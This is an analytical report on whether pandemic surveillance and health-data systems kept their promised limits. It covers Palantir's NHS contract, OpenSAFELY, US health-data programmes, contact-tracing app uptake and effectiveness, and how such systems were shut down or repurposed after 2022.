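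The default was hard to use. The government had to give 90 days' notice if it did not plan to extend the contract. The previous procurement had taken more than 15 months, and Ayub Bhayat, NHS England's data director, could not say whether a new supplier could be ready by March. A government review then concluded that switching within four months would be too disruptive, according to Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026). Renewal was the only practical choice because the health service had failed to prepare an alternative earlier.

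On 16 November 2026 another health minister, James Frith, announced a two-year extension of Palantir's NHS contract, which he called "a bridge, not the destination". *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that a new tender will begin in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid. The legal campaign group Foxglove noted that ministers could have told Palantir its contract was ending, but had chosen to continue it (Hegarty, 2026, *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*). The independent evaluation of the platform is also due in 2029, so it could not have informed the decision to extend.

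Government departments can leave Palantir when the system is smaller. In 2021 the health department set out to move its adult social care data from a Palantir system to one it would run itself, according to openDemocracy. Gill said the housing ministry had also ended a Palantir contract for the scheme that housed Ukrainian refugees.

### OpenSAFELY: sending the code to the records

In 2020 researchers at the University of Oxford built OpenSAFELY, a system for studying GP records without giving anyone a copy of them. A researcher writes the analysis as code and tests it on invented data. The code then runs on pseudonymised patient records inside the secure systems of the companies that already store them for GP practices. The researcher receives only summary results, such as totals, after staff check that these reveal nothing about individuals. A public log lists the projects that have run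 code.

Like exposure notification, this is a technical limit. It makes it very difficult to browse or take away a patient's record, but it doesn't restrict which questions researchers ask, because code can count cancer patients as easily as Covid patients. The law restricted the questions. Until 2025 the system ran only under the COVID-19 Public Health Directions 2020, formal instructions from the health secretary that, according to OpenSAFELY's website, permitted only research related to the pandemic.

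In 2025 the government issued new directions that extended the service to research on subjects other than Covid. Covid research continues under the 2020 directions, and the other research has a separate legal basis, the *NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service Pilot Directions 2025*, according to NHS England's *OpenSAFELY COVID-19 and Data Analytics services*. The service for non-Covid research is a pilot that ends on 31 March 2027, according to *Expansion of the OpenSAFELY secure COVID-19 research platform* (2025), a letter in which NHS England asked GP practices to instruct their software suppliers to take part.

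The government therefore revised the original rule limiting use to Covid research, with the support of the main doctors' union, the professional body for GPs and the privacy campaigners medConfidential (NHS England's *Expansion of OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform*). Citizens' juries had also preferred this design. *Federated Data Platform*, a position paper from the Faculty of Clinical Informatics, reports that 77 percent of jurors very much supported the decision to introduce OpenSAFELY during the pandemic, compared with 38 percent for the Data Store. Many jurors thought the government had told the public too little about the data sharing.

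medConfidential reacted very differently to another extension. In February 2026 the health secretary directed NHS England to use coded GP data that it had collected for Covid purposes, and could share only for Covid research, in approved studies of other diseases. medConfidential (2026) says this breaks the government's promise that the data was for the pandemic only, and that the health secretary can now reuse every patient's data however he likes, unless they have opted out.

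The second complaint is too strong. NHS England's *GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026) limits studies to the records of participants who have explicitly consented, or who lack the capacity to consent and whose inclusion the law allows. The first complaint is harder to dismiss. NHS England obtained the records by citing an emergency, and a later minister gave them another purpose without collecting them again. Formally this too is a revision, but the data was already held centrally, so GPs who objected to the new purpose could no longer refuse to supply it. By contrast, when medConfidential accepted a wider purpose for OpenSAFELY, the records stayed where they were.

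### HHS Protect

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) launched HHS Protect in April 2020. Like the Data Store, it ran on Palantir's Foundry, and it combined figures on hospital beds, testing and supplies from about 200 sources. Burke and colleagues reported in an Associated Press investigation that Palantir's two contracts for the department's pandemic response that year were worth $24.9 million. Officials said the platform held no personally identifiable information.

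In July 2020 the Trump administration told hospitals to stop reporting their daily figures to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and send them instead to HHS, which fed them into HHS Protect. Many public health experts worried that the White House would hide or alter the numbers. The change caused confusion and gaps at first, but in December HHS began publishing figures for individual hospitals, which gave outsiders more detail than before.

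The other fear was that the platform would come to include data on individual patients and that immigration authorities, another Palantir customer, would get access to it. Documents obtained by the immigrant rights group Just Futures Law, and reviewed by Burke and her colleagues, show that officials considered adding "identifiable patient data", possibly including information on mental health and drug use from shelters, jails, detox centres and schools. The group's director said the plans seemed to lack safeguards. By 2022 the CDC had taken over the platform. A CDC spokesman, Kevin Griffis, said that year that it used no such individual-level information and that he could not comment on discussions under the previous administration.

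The documents show that officials considered going well beyond the pandemic, but not that they did so. Griffis's denial is the main evidence that the publicly stated promise was kept. It is also unclear how hard the promise was to keep, since nobody outside the government knows how far the proposals got or why they stopped.

Palantir's role also grew in the United States. In December 2022 the CDC gave the company a five-year, $443 million contract to combine HHS Protect with other systems for tracking disease and distributing vaccines. The purpose was still public health, so this was more an expansion of the programme than a change of use.

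Something close to what critics had feared about immigration did happen in 2025, but with different data. The federal agency that runs Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, agreed to give immigration authorities access to enrollees' personal details, and a group of states sued. Those details came from ordinary insurance records that the government already held and that had nothing to do with HHS Protect or the pandemic.

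### Phone locations from Cuebiq

The CDC also bought location data. Burke and colleagues describe a July 2021 contract with Cuebiq, which collects locations from phone apps, for data from at least 20 million devices. Researchers could use the data to estimate how much worse the pandemic would have been without stay-at-home orders and business closures, or to examine the effect of closing the borders. The people whose phones supplied the data had at most accepted an app's terms, and had not agreed to a government programme.

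Griffis said the CDC had acquired aggregate, anonymous data with extensive privacy protections. That description fits poorly with the contract, under which the data came with a "device ID", a code that normally corresponds to one phone. Tracking one phone for several weeks often reveals where its owner sleeps and works, and so who the owner is. Critics feared the purchase would make it normal for governments to buy such data. There is no public evidence that the CDC tried to identify anyone or passed the data to the police. Griffis did not say whether the agency was still using the data.

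Google and Apple banned location collection only in apps that used their exposure notification system, so the CDC's purchase of location data did not breach the ban. The purchase shows how limited such a rule can be when the same kind of data is for sale elsewhere.

### Doctors on FaceTime

On 17 March 2020 the office that enforces the main US health-privacy law, HIPAA, announced that it would not penalise doctors for seeing patients over ordinary video apps such as FaceTime, Skype or Zoom. Normally the company providing the software must sign a contract accepting duties under HIPAA. The waiver covered appointments for any condition if the doctor acted in good faith, but excluded public platforms such as Facebook Live.

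Privacy advocates worried about what the companies would do with the data and whether the lower standard would become permanent. The waiver was tied to the national public health emergency, which the government kept renewing for more than three years. Both ended on 11 May 2023, but doctors had another 90 days, until 9 August, to switch to services that met the usual rules.

Few people had much to gain from keeping the waiver, unlike the Data Store. Remote appointments remained popular, but by 2023 doctors could easily buy HIPAA-compliant video software, so they could continue the appointments without the waiver. When it ended, the rules applied again to new calls, but this did not affect any data the apps had already collected.

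## 2020 to 2023: what the promises did for uptake, trust and health

Supporters of strict privacy limits defended them on practical as well as moral grounds. A contact tracing app works better the more people install it, and supporters argued that people would refuse an app they did not trust. Critics replied that the limits kept useful information from health officials and that people died as a result. Researchers tested parts of both claims, first by asking people about hypothetical apps and later by measuring the effects of real ones.

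### Experiments with imaginary apps

The main experiments used conjoint analysis, a market research method in which researchers vary several features of a product at random to work out how much each one changes people's answers. Zhang, Kreps and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 American adults in June 2020 for *Americans’ perceptions of privacy and surveillance in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020). Each respondent read a short news article about one invented app. The articles varied the developer, the name, where the app stored data, when it would expire, how many users it needed, and whether it used GPS or Bluetooth. The 1,883 respondents with smartphones then rated how likely they were to install it, from 0 to 100.

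The average answer was 47. Storing data on phones instead of a central server raised it by 5.4 points, and no other feature had a statistically significant effect. Promising that the app would expire when the pandemic ended, or when a vaccine arrived, did no better than saying nothing about expiry. This was a weak test of sunset clauses, because no article described an app that would run indefinitely. Although every article said the app would not identify people by name, 31 percent of respondents thought it would send them the names of infected contacts.

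A British experiment a month earlier had suggested the opposite. Horvath, Banducci and James (2020), in *Citizens’ Attitudes to Contact Tracing Apps*, asked 1,504 people to choose between two apps, five times each. Respondents picked a centralised app run by the NHS in 56 percent of the comparisons that included one, compared with 48 percent for a decentralised app and 46 percent for a centralised app run by the government. Warning some respondents beforehand that data breaches were becoming more common made almost no difference. The experiment shows which apps people preferred, but not how many would have installed them.

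The British result suggests that people may care more about who holds their data than where it is stored, at least when the holder is as well liked as the NHS. In the American experiment, naming a different developer had no clear effect. Respondents in both experiments were not told whether police could see the data, so the results give no direct estimate of what Singapore's government would have lost by announcing the police exception at the start.

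Other conjoint studies examined factors besides privacy. *Learning From the Past to Improve the Future* summarises work in Germany and Britain suggesting that extra benefits, such as priority testing, could help raise adoption above 60 percent. Further studies found that payments would also persuade people.

A promised end date may have made so little difference partly because people did not believe such promises. In *COVID-19 Contact Tracing and Privacy* (2020), a survey repeated over time, 72 percent of respondents thought their government was unlikely to delete their location data, and 69 percent thought it was unlikely to use the data only for COVID-19.

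### Who installed the real ones

*To Use or Not to Use a COVID-19 Contact Tracing App* (Jones and Thompson, 2021) reported that 56 percent of respondents to a survey in Wales in May 2020 intended to use a contact tracing app, though three quarters of the people contacted had not replied. After the NHS app launched, *What can our experience with the NHS COVID-19 contact tracing app teach* (Exley, Al-Haboubi and Mays, 2023) followed about 2,000 smartphone users in England and Wales for a year. The share who had installed the app stayed at around half, lower than earlier surveys had suggested.

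The gap between what people said they would do and what they reported doing was wider for isolation after an alert. Dowthwaite, Fischer and colleagues surveyed 1,001 people in December 2020 for *Public Adoption of and Trust in the NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App* (2021). Among app users who had never been told to isolate, 71 percent said they would comply fully, but only 45 percent of the 66 users who had been told to isolate said they had done so.

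Uptake varied widely between countries. The European figures below are downloads by mid-2021 as a share of the population. The rights group Liberties collected them, and AlgorithmWatch's *Digital contact tracing apps* reported them. The Australian figure is based on the 7.6 million registrations that the trade magazine Information Age reported. Singapore's is the share of people over six who had enrolled by 30 April 2021, from Balakrishnan's *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (2021).

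| Country | Uptake | Where contact records were matched |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 92% | Central server |
| Ireland | 49% | Phones |
| Finland | 45% | Phones |
| Denmark | 38% | Phones |
| England and Wales | 36% | Phones |
| Germany | 33% | Phones |
| Australia | about 30% | Central server |
| Spain | 19% | Phones |
| Italy | 17% | Phones |
| Poland | 4% | Phones |
| Croatia | 2% | Phones |

All nine European apps used the Google and Apple system, so its privacy protections cannot explain why Ireland's uptake was more than twenty times Croatia's. Australia had the strictest law of any country here but missed its uptake target of 40 percent.

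Uptake also differed within countries. In the survey by Dowthwaite and colleagues, 42 percent of Black, Asian and minority ethnic respondents had installed the NHS app and kept it, against 50 percent of white respondents. Most of that gap came from people deleting the app, since 56 percent of minority ethnic respondents and 58 percent of white respondents had installed it at some point. Only 115 respondents were in the minority ethnic group, so the 42 percent could be off by about nine points either way. But this group also said they worried more about how the app would use their data, trusted the NHS less, and felt more strongly that they had had no choice about downloading it.

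### When use was compulsory

Compulsion explains much of Singapore's high figure. Huang, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools*, interviewed 4,097 patients and visitors at a public hospital between July 2020 and February 2021. In early July only 8 of the 34 older women they interviewed were using TraceTogether. Uptake climbed quickly after the government announced in October that people would need the app or token to enter public venues. By mid-February more than 90 percent of respondents over 50 were using it. Their comments about it became more negative over the same months.

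China's health codes are the clearest case of a widely adopted system with weak limits on how data could be used. Both the codes and Western Australia's check-ins relied on compulsion, so neither government needed the public's trust to collect the data, at least at first.

A milder version of the same pressure worked in England, where the limits were strong. In spring 2021 visitors to reopened venues had to leave their contact details, most easily by scanning a code with the NHS app. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) reports that active users rose from about 13.5 million in December to 18 million in early July. However, the number of phones with contact tracing switched on never exceeded 13.9 million, so several million people had the app without its main function.

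### Singapore after the disclosure

Few people left TraceTogether when they learned in January 2021 that police could obtain its data. At the time 78 percent of residents were taking part, and if they had joined because they believed the minister's promise, more of them should have left. Over the next month 350 people asked the government to delete their data, while more than 390,000 joined, Mothership reported. The government had received only 1,155 such requests by the end of April. *Requests to deregister from TraceTogether programme* (Teo, 2022) gives a figure of about 5,900 people removed at their own request between January 2021 and April 2022.

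Balakrishnan concluded that Singaporeans knew he had misspoken but still trusted the system and the police. The figures do not show that, because people were also joining to get into shops and offices. In *The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2024) give both December 2020 and June 2021 as the start of the requirement. They report that in January and February people could still check in without TraceTogether by scanning a venue's code. However, anyone who joined in January knew the rule was coming.

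Deletion requests also leave out people who avoided tracing without filing one. *Exploring the Drivers and Barriers to Uptake for Digital Contact Tracing* (2021) notes that many Singaporeans claimed to have deleted the app. Anyone who did so without filing a request presumably stayed in the official total. Others could switch off Bluetooth, and one woman told Kang and her colleagues that she could leave her token at home.

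The evidence on opinion is clearer. Huang and colleagues scored the sentiment of the words respondents used about their concerns, and the average was lowest in January 2021. In January and February, about one in six of the phrases analysed on data security referred to the Criminal Procedure Code. They interviewed different people each month, all at one hospital, and scoring words is a crude way to measure feeling, but the timing is consistent with concern about the Code having lowered sentiment.

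Kang and colleagues surveyed 626 TraceTogether users early in 2021 and again that August. People who trusted the government more at the start had fewer privacy concerns later. Those concerns only slightly reduced willingness to keep using TraceTogether voluntarily, while belief in its benefits greatly increased it. The first round came after the disclosure, so the survey cannot show how much trust the government had already lost. One interviewee felt betrayed, and another said only criminals had reason to worry.

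Support can also fall without a broken promise. Exley, Boadu and colleagues (2026) found in *Characteristics Influencing Support for the National Health Service COVID-19 App* that the share of smartphone users who supported the NHS app fell from 56 percent in October 2020 to 29 percent in December 2021. They suggest that people had lost faith in the government's handling of the pandemic. In both countries use held up much better than opinion, so a government that tracked only enrolment would have missed the decline in support.

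### The estimate for England and Wales

Kendall and colleagues estimate that the NHS app's alerts prevented about 1 million cases in its first year, along with 44,000 hospital admissions and 9,600 deaths. Nobody can observe an infection that did not happen, so they calculated the number for each day by multiplying five quantities:

cases averted = alerts sent × share of alerted people who were infected × share of their infectious period affected by the alert × reduction in their risky contacts × size of the chain of infections each would have started

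The researchers counted about 7 million alerts. They estimated the second quantity from users who reported a positive test soon after an alert, a method that misses infected people who never took or reported a test. The third depends on how soon people would have found out anyway, for instance from symptoms, and the data on that were poor.

The fourth was largely an assumption. The researchers assumed that an alert led people to cut their risky contacts by 60 percent until mid-May 2021 and by 40 percent after that. Higher and lower values gave a range of 450,000 to 1.4 million cases and 4,600 to 13,000 deaths. This range reflects uncertainty about people's behaviour and is not an ordinary statistical margin of error. They also assumed that the government would have imposed the same restrictions without the app.

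Two findings give good reason to think the effect was real. Users who had just received an alert were always at least twice as likely to report a positive test as a random person over 16 was to test positive, and in May 2021 they were 26 times as likely. A change of settings in October 2020 also created an accidental experiment by nearly tripling the number of alerts per case. In an earlier study of the app's first three months, Chris Wymant and colleagues found that its estimated effect rose by a similar factor.

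That earlier study used a model like the one above to estimate 284,000 cases averted, and a comparison of areas with higher and lower uptake to estimate 594,000. The second figure may include benefits missing from the model, or it may reflect other differences between the areas. *Comparative effectiveness of contact tracing interventions*, a systematic review, rated the study the best of its kind.

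Florian Gallwitz, a German professor of media informatics, thought rolling dice would work about as well as the alerts. AlgorithmWatch reports his objection that in Denmark, which recorded the figure directly, only 0.9 percent of people who received an alert tested positive. Wymant's team had estimated 5 to 7 percent for England and Wales. The later comparison with random members of the public counters his claim about dice, but it doesn't resolve the doubts about how people behaved after an alert.

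Several of the researchers worked for the UK Health Security Agency, which was responsible for the app. Their estimate is still the most detailed available, and even its lower end is a substantial benefit, but the exact figure of a million is much less certain.

### Why COVIDSafe found so little

Australia's app, COVIDSafe, contributed almost nothing by comparison. *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness* describes a study of every adult case in New South Wales from May to November 2020. The app detected 15 percent of the close contacts it should have found, and most of the people it flagged were not close contacts. It identified 17 contacts whom human tracers had missed, or 0.07 percent of the total. Tracers also had to spend time checking its suggestions.

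The government's own report, as described by Information Age, found that only 779 of the more than 30,000 Australian cases up to May 2021 had involved COVIDSafe, which had cost almost $10 million in payments to private developers. The report attributed this to Australia's success in containing the virus, which is part of the explanation. The NHS app had far more chances to be useful, because its users reported about 2.1 million positive results in its first year. But low case numbers cannot explain why COVIDSafe missed most of the contacts it had a chance to detect.

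### Did the limits cost lives?

The philosophers Lucie White and Philippe van Basshuysen, whose paper AlgorithmWatch discusses, argue, like Levy, that a central system could have acted on symptoms before a test. The argument is plausible, but the record of the central systems does little to support it. COVIDSafe used a central system and failed. In a trial with 18 hospital doctors in May 2020, TraceTogether detected none of the contacts listed in medical records. Balakrishnan (2021), in *COS Debate 2021*, credited TraceTogether and the SafeEntry check-in system with helping to cut the time needed to find and quarantine contacts from four days to one and a half, but he offered no comparison that would separate their effect from that of other changes.

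Norway's first app provides better evidence for the critics. *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing* (Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues, 2021) used the app's central records to estimate that the technology worked about 80 percent of the time. At least 11 percent of the close contacts the app found were people whom manual tracers could not have identified. The study measured contacts, not infections prevented, and it was possible only because the app had collected the kind of data that the regulator objected to.

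The decentralised apps were harder to evaluate and sometimes performed badly. *Individual level analysis of digital proximity tracing for COVID-19 in Belgium* followed a testing programme for about 50,000 students in Leuven in the winter of 2021–22. The app alerted only 4.3 percent of exposed contacts, and conventional tracing found ten times as many cases. According to the paper, losses at every step caused the poor results, and the app's privacy-centred design had made such problems difficult to detect.

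Requiring consent probably reduced the apps' effectiveness more. In England and Wales, only 40 to 55 percent of users who reported a positive test agreed to let the app warn their contacts. In Ireland, researchers found about a quarter of the uploads they expected. Automatic warnings might have roughly doubled the number of alerts in England and Wales, if people had still installed the app and reported their results. The NHS's abandoned central app would also have left the decision to the user, so this loss was not due to decentralisation as such.

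The critics also have a strong point about timing. The NHS app arrived six months later than planned, after the first version had failed on iPhones and the government had changed designs. An app that worked in the spring of 2020 might have saved lives. One can blame the delay on Apple's rule or on the government's decision to build an app that was bound to work badly under that rule, depending on who one thinks should have given way.

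The evidence also doesn't show that privacy limits made adoption possible. Singapore reached 92 percent uptake after its privacy promise had failed, and Croatia reached 2 percent with the full protection of the Google and Apple design. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Lessons from the App Store* (2023), a review of 34 countries, found no clear evidence of how the apps' technical properties affected uptake.

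In the American experiment, decentralised storage raised willingness to use a contact-tracing app by about five percentage points. Wymant and colleagues estimated that each extra point of uptake reduced cases by 0.8 or 2.3 percent, depending on the method. Multiplying the two suggests 4 to 12 percent fewer cases. This should not be taken as a forecast, because it combines American intentions with British epidemiology, but it shows that even a modest gain in willingness could matter where use is voluntary.

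Much of that gain depends on people knowing about the protection and believing in it. Among those who told Dowthwaite and colleagues that they did not intend to install the NHS app, 40 percent said they did not want to be tracked, the most common reason given. The app did not track anyone's location. These respondents also tended to doubt that it would delete their data when it was supposed to.

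## 2022 to 2026: which systems were switched off and which stayed

Most respondents to a 2020 survey doubted that their government would delete their location data. Nobody could check whether they were right until governments began closing their pandemic systems in 2022, and the answer depends on what counts as closing one. A ministry can withdraw an app but keep its records, delete the records but keep the software ready for another outbreak, or get rid of both but keep the law that let it collect the data.

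### Two surveys of the aftermath

*Lessons from the App Store*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, is the broadest review. It covers contact tracing apps and digital vaccine passports in 34 countries. A vaccine passport is proof of vaccination, recovery or a negative test, which people showed to travel or enter a venue. The researchers scored countries by deaths, cases and vaccination rates as of June 2022, then picked high, middling and low scorers from each region. For each country, they looked for reports of surveillance, repurposed data and infringed rights. They searched the web, issued an open call for evidence, held an expert workshop and worked with consultants from Brazil, India, Egypt, China and South Africa.

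Most of the 34 countries relied on existing laws. The institute found that only a few made robust rules specifically for these technologies, and named the United Kingdom, the EU's member states, Taiwan and South Korea as examples. The choice of examples is debatable, because British ministers rejected a parliamentary committee's proposal for a law to govern the NHS app, and the list omits Australia, which was in the sample and had passed a strict act for COVIDSafe.

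The institute also reported that only a minority of countries, including Australia, Canada and Estonia, had both withdrawn their contact tracing app and deleted the data. That count dates from May 2023, so it leaves out Singapore, which finished deleting its data in February 2024. It may also miss countries that deleted data without publicity, because the researchers relied largely on English-language media and often could not find official policy papers.

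The institute found no misuse of any app built on the Google and Apple system, but several cases of misuse involving central databases. The outcomes of police requests in Singapore and Mainz fit this pattern. The finding is weaker evidence about the companies themselves because, as the institute acknowledges, outsiders can hardly verify how a technology company processes data inside its own software.

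For a December 2022 Associated Press investigation, Burke and colleagues spent more than a year interviewing sources and reading thousands of documents to trace how governments had turned pandemic technology to other uses. They found examples in China, Israel, India and Australia, and plans for much wider data sharing in the United States. Reporting like this can establish that something happened, sometimes from documents that no survey would have found. But the reporters were looking for misuse and did not count the systems in which they found none, so their work does not show how common misuse was.

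It also appeared before most of the shutdowns. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital surveillance, told the reporters that any new monitoring power "has a long tail and is a ratcheting system". A Human Rights Watch researcher was sure that China's health codes would outlast the pandemic. The Chinese authorities later phased the codes out, though some cities found other uses for the technology. The predictions were reasonable in 2022, but the later record is more mixed.

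### The end of exposure notification

Google and Apple's promise to shut down their system became firmer during 2020. In April, they wrote in the first version of their *Exposure Notification Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) that they "can disable" it region by region when it was no longer needed, which did not commit them to doing so. By September, they had changed the wording to "will disable" in their *Exposure Notifications Frequently Asked Questions* (2020). They did not explain in either version who would decide that a region no longer needed the system, or how.

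In spring 2023 Apple gave health authorities a way to end the service themselves. According to 9to5Mac's *iOS 16.4 allows health authorities to end their support*, an iPhone would then notify its owner that it had stopped logging nearby devices and that the exposure data collected "is automatically deleted".

Most of the American apps shut down on 11 May 2023, the day the federal public health emergency expired. They depended on national servers that the Association of Public Health Laboratories had run since August 2020. At the peak, 28 states used the servers (Powers, 2023, *Successful COVID-19 exposure notification system shuts down in most states*). Some states had already left, and most of the others stopped when the association, Apple and Google withdrew support for key components.

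Virginia presented the closure of its COVIDWISE app as a promise kept. "We stated from day one" that the app would be shut down when it was no longer needed, an official said in the Virginia Department of Health's *COVIDWISE Exposure Notifications App to be Retired* (2023). The department may well have meant it, but by then it had little choice, because the app could not work without the national key server.

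Arizona's app kept running. Wehealth had developed it with the University of Arizona and ran its own servers. In *Exposure Notifications in the US after Public Health Emergency*, Halai expected the app to keep working for the foreseeable future. The company had some evidence that people still wanted it. Of the users who had been warned of an exposure and answered its survey in early 2023, 70 percent were 50 or older, and 37 percent had a weakened immune system or another risk of severe illness. The survey was voluntary, so respondents may not be typical of all users.

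Apple and Google then turned off the underlying system for everyone on 18 September 2023 (Google's *Exposure Notifications API service update*, 2023). COVID-19 cases were rising again, and users asked Wehealth why the system was being shut down now. The company replied that it did not know and "had no choice or say in this matter" (Wehealth's *Google & Apple have shut down Exposure Notifications*).

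The companies therefore kept their promise to shut the system down, although an operator in one region still thought it was needed. The control over phones that had let them refuse France in 2020 now let them close the system while a health service wanted more time. The people who lost something were high-risk users who had chosen to take part. The companies gave up nothing, since they had promised not to make money from the system and no longer had to maintain it. In this report's terms, the commitment to shut down was untested, so it shows little about how either company would treat a promise to close something profitable.

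Very little data remained. California's public health department, CDPH, told users that its app had never collected or stored names or locations. That autumn Google removed the exposure notification controls from Android's settings, according to 9to5Google's *Google has removed Android’s COVID-19 exposure notification settings*. People still know how to build such a system, and CDPH said it would study the use of its app against other diseases. Wehealth began work on a replacement that would need no special support from Apple or Google. If it succeeds, the two companies' contract terms will no longer apply, so Wehealth and the health authorities will agree on the privacy rules themselves.

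### A law that expired and a network that did not

The EU Digital COVID Certificate was a QR code recording a vaccination, a test result or recovery from the disease. The issuing authority signed it digitally, and anyone checking the code could verify the signature with a published key. An exchange called the EU Gateway passed these keys between countries. A border guard in Portugal could therefore check a Finnish certificate without consulting a database of Finnish patients.

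The regulation that created the certificate applied from 1 July 2021 and was due to expire a year later. The European Union justified extending it by saying that the pandemic was continuing. The European Parliament's *EU Digital COVID Certificate* (2022) records a vote of 453 to 119 for one more year, and the extension became law on 29 June 2022, a day before the deadline. The extension required a public vote, unlike the renewals of England's COPI notices.

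The extra year was longer than needed. According to the European Commission's *EU Digital COVID Certificate*, no EU country has restricted travel from another because of COVID-19 since August 2022. The regulation therefore stayed in force for ten months after borders inside the EU had stopped requiring the certificate. A fixed expiry date can keep a power in force after it is no longer needed. But the EU did not renew the regulation again, and it expired on 30 June 2023.

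The next day the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the technology. By then countries had issued more than 2.3 billion certificates, and 51 countries and territories outside the EU had joined the system. Three days before the regulation lapsed, EU governments adopted a non-binding recommendation encouraging member states to join the WHO's network and to keep issuing certificates to people who asked for them. According to the text reproduced in Europalov's *Globalt digitalt helsesertifikatnettverk etablert av WHO*, states were also to register their signing keys before the deadline so that the keys would stay technically valid for as long as possible. The Commission planned to run the Gateway until the end of December. The regulation expired on schedule, but the system continued under the recommendation for another six months.

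WHO's *Global Digital Health Certification Network* describes a system meant to cover more than COVID-19. By October 2024 eighty countries had joined, and WHO was extending it to health cards for pilgrims making the Hajj. A year later the EU and WHO started a project in sub-Saharan Africa, where only Benin, Cabo Verde, Seychelles and Togo had joined the original scheme. The European Commission's *WHO and European Union launch collaboration* (2025) mentions a digital version of the "yellow card", the paper certificate travellers use to prove vaccination against yellow fever. In March 2026 WHO described digital wallets for health records that would use the same network to confirm that documents are genuine.

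In 2021 the Ada Lovelace Institute had warned that vaccine passports could set precedents for wider systems of identification and surveillance. The network is emergency infrastructure that became permanent, but it is a poor example of function creep in Koops's sense, because officials announced each step and countries can decline to join. No store of personal data was transferred either. The WHO validates signatures and has no access to the records behind them, which stay with national governments. How well those governments protect the records depends on their own laws, and the European regulation no longer sets a common standard.

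The institute also describes the European digital identity wallet, an app for proving one's identity, as following the certificate's perceived success. The certificate may have helped the wallet politically, but it cannot have been the origin of the idea, because the Commission proposed the wallet in June 2021, about a month before the certificate took effect.

Each country decided whether people needed a domestic vaccine pass for restaurants or concerts. France and Türkiye introduced passes in the summer of 2021 and had stopped enforcing them by August 2022. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted in 2023 that both countries still had the infrastructure and could use it again at any time. People had protested against the passes in more than half of the countries the institute studied.

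### The safeguards that lapsed before the app

India's Aarogya Setu, which used Bluetooth and GPS, was one of the world's most widely installed contact tracing apps. In spring 2020 the government ordered public and private employees to download it. Critics pointed out that no law supported the order. On 17 May, after a challenge in the Kerala High Court, the home ministry changed the requirement to "best effort".

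No act of parliament governed the data either. An executive document, the Data Access and Sharing Protocol, restricted what officials could do with the data and how long they could keep it. Under a sunset clause, the protocol would lapse after six months unless a government committee, the Empowered Group on Technology and Data Management, extended it because the pandemic was continuing. The government dissolved that group in September 2020, yet the protocol remained in place until May 2022, according to evidence that the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, gave the Ada Lovelace Institute.

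The drafters should have applied the sunset clause to the Aarogya Setu app, but they applied it to the rules that protected users, so the app kept running after those rules ended. People who heard about the clause in 2020 would probably have expected the app to end and the protections to stay. By July 2022 the government had turned Aarogya Setu into a general health app, through which people could open a national health account and link their medical records to it.

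In February 2023 a minister told Parliament that the government had discontinued the app's contact tracing feature and deleted the contact data. If that is correct, the most sensitive records are gone, and the new health services depend on information people have supplied since. India had no data protection regulator at the time that could check the deletion, as Australia's did for COVIDSafe. Deleting the data would also not have removed any copies officials had already shared. *Pandemic surveillance*, a 2022 article by Bacchi for the Thomson Reuters Foundation, reports that authorities in Jammu and Kashmir admitted sharing data from a contact tracing app with the local police.

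Saudi Arabia made a similar change on a larger scale. Its contact tracing app, Tawakkalna, became a comprehensive digital identity system, for which the United Nations gave it a public service award in 2022. This kind of reuse appeals to governments because the hard part is persuading or compelling millions of people to install an official app, and after the emergency the app is already on their phones.

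### Luca and ZOE

Private companies had the same advantage. Luca, the German check-in app whose records police in Mainz had obtained, lost its original purpose in 2022 as states stopped requiring restaurants to collect contact details. Its director, Patrick Hennig, told Bacchi that March that the company's experience could easily be used for restaurant payments or hotel check-ins. He said people would share data "if they really see benefit". The company launched a payment service later that year.

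Paying for a meal through Luca did not require anyone's old visit records, and each customer had to choose to do it, so the change was much less worrying than the police request. But the company kept an app on millions of phones and relationships with thousands of venues, which it had acquired partly because state governments paid for the system and encouraged people to use it. Estelle Massé of the digital rights group Access Now argued that governments that had pushed people to install such apps also had a duty to help remove them and to make sure companies did not repurpose them. Germany's states could have written these requirements into their contracts with Luca, but by 2022 they had little bargaining power left.

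The smaller check-in services in Britain attracted less attention, although some had worse terms. Bacchi mentions reports that pubs and restaurants used QR code apps whose terms, which customers were unlikely to read, let the operators keep customer data for years and share it.

ZOE, a British nutrition company, started a symptom-reporting app with scientists at King's College London in March 2020. Several million volunteers recorded how they felt each day, and their reports helped establish loss of smell as a sign of infection. After the British government stopped funding the project in 2022, the company renamed it the ZOE Health Study and began asking contributors about other conditions. The volunteers had joined a research project and could stop reporting whenever they liked, but agreeing to help track an epidemic did not mean agreeing to help a nutrition company study diet and general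 health. Whether the change was fair depends largely on how clearly the company asked for consent again.

### Facial recognition in Hyderabad

Police in Hyderabad, the capital of the Indian state of Telangana, had been adding cameras and facial recognition before the pandemic. In May 2020 the state's police chief announced software that searched camera footage for people without masks. More than a year later, officers posted pictures of themselves scanning faces with hand-held tablets. An inspector told Burke and colleagues that officers used the tablets to photograph people without masks and record their names and phone numbers. If someone seemed suspicious, officers could also scan the person's face or fingerprints to check for a criminal record.

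During a surge of infections in 2021, police stopped S. Q. Masood, a government transparency activist, and his father-in-law in a mainly Muslim market area. The officers told Masood to take off his mask for a photograph. He refused, and they photographed him with it on. He then sued in the Telangana High Court to learn why they had taken the picture and to limit the use of facial recognition more widely.

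The police said they had not run Masood's photograph against any database, and that they used facial recognition only when investigating a crime or suspected crime. The second statement is hard to reconcile with the inspector's account of officers scanning anyone they suspected. Police also showed the reporters how an app on the tablets used on the street could compare a face with a database of criminals. None of this proves that they scanned his photograph. A court could find out by ordering the police to produce the system's logs, if any exist. At the end of 2022, his lawyers were still waiting for a hearing date.

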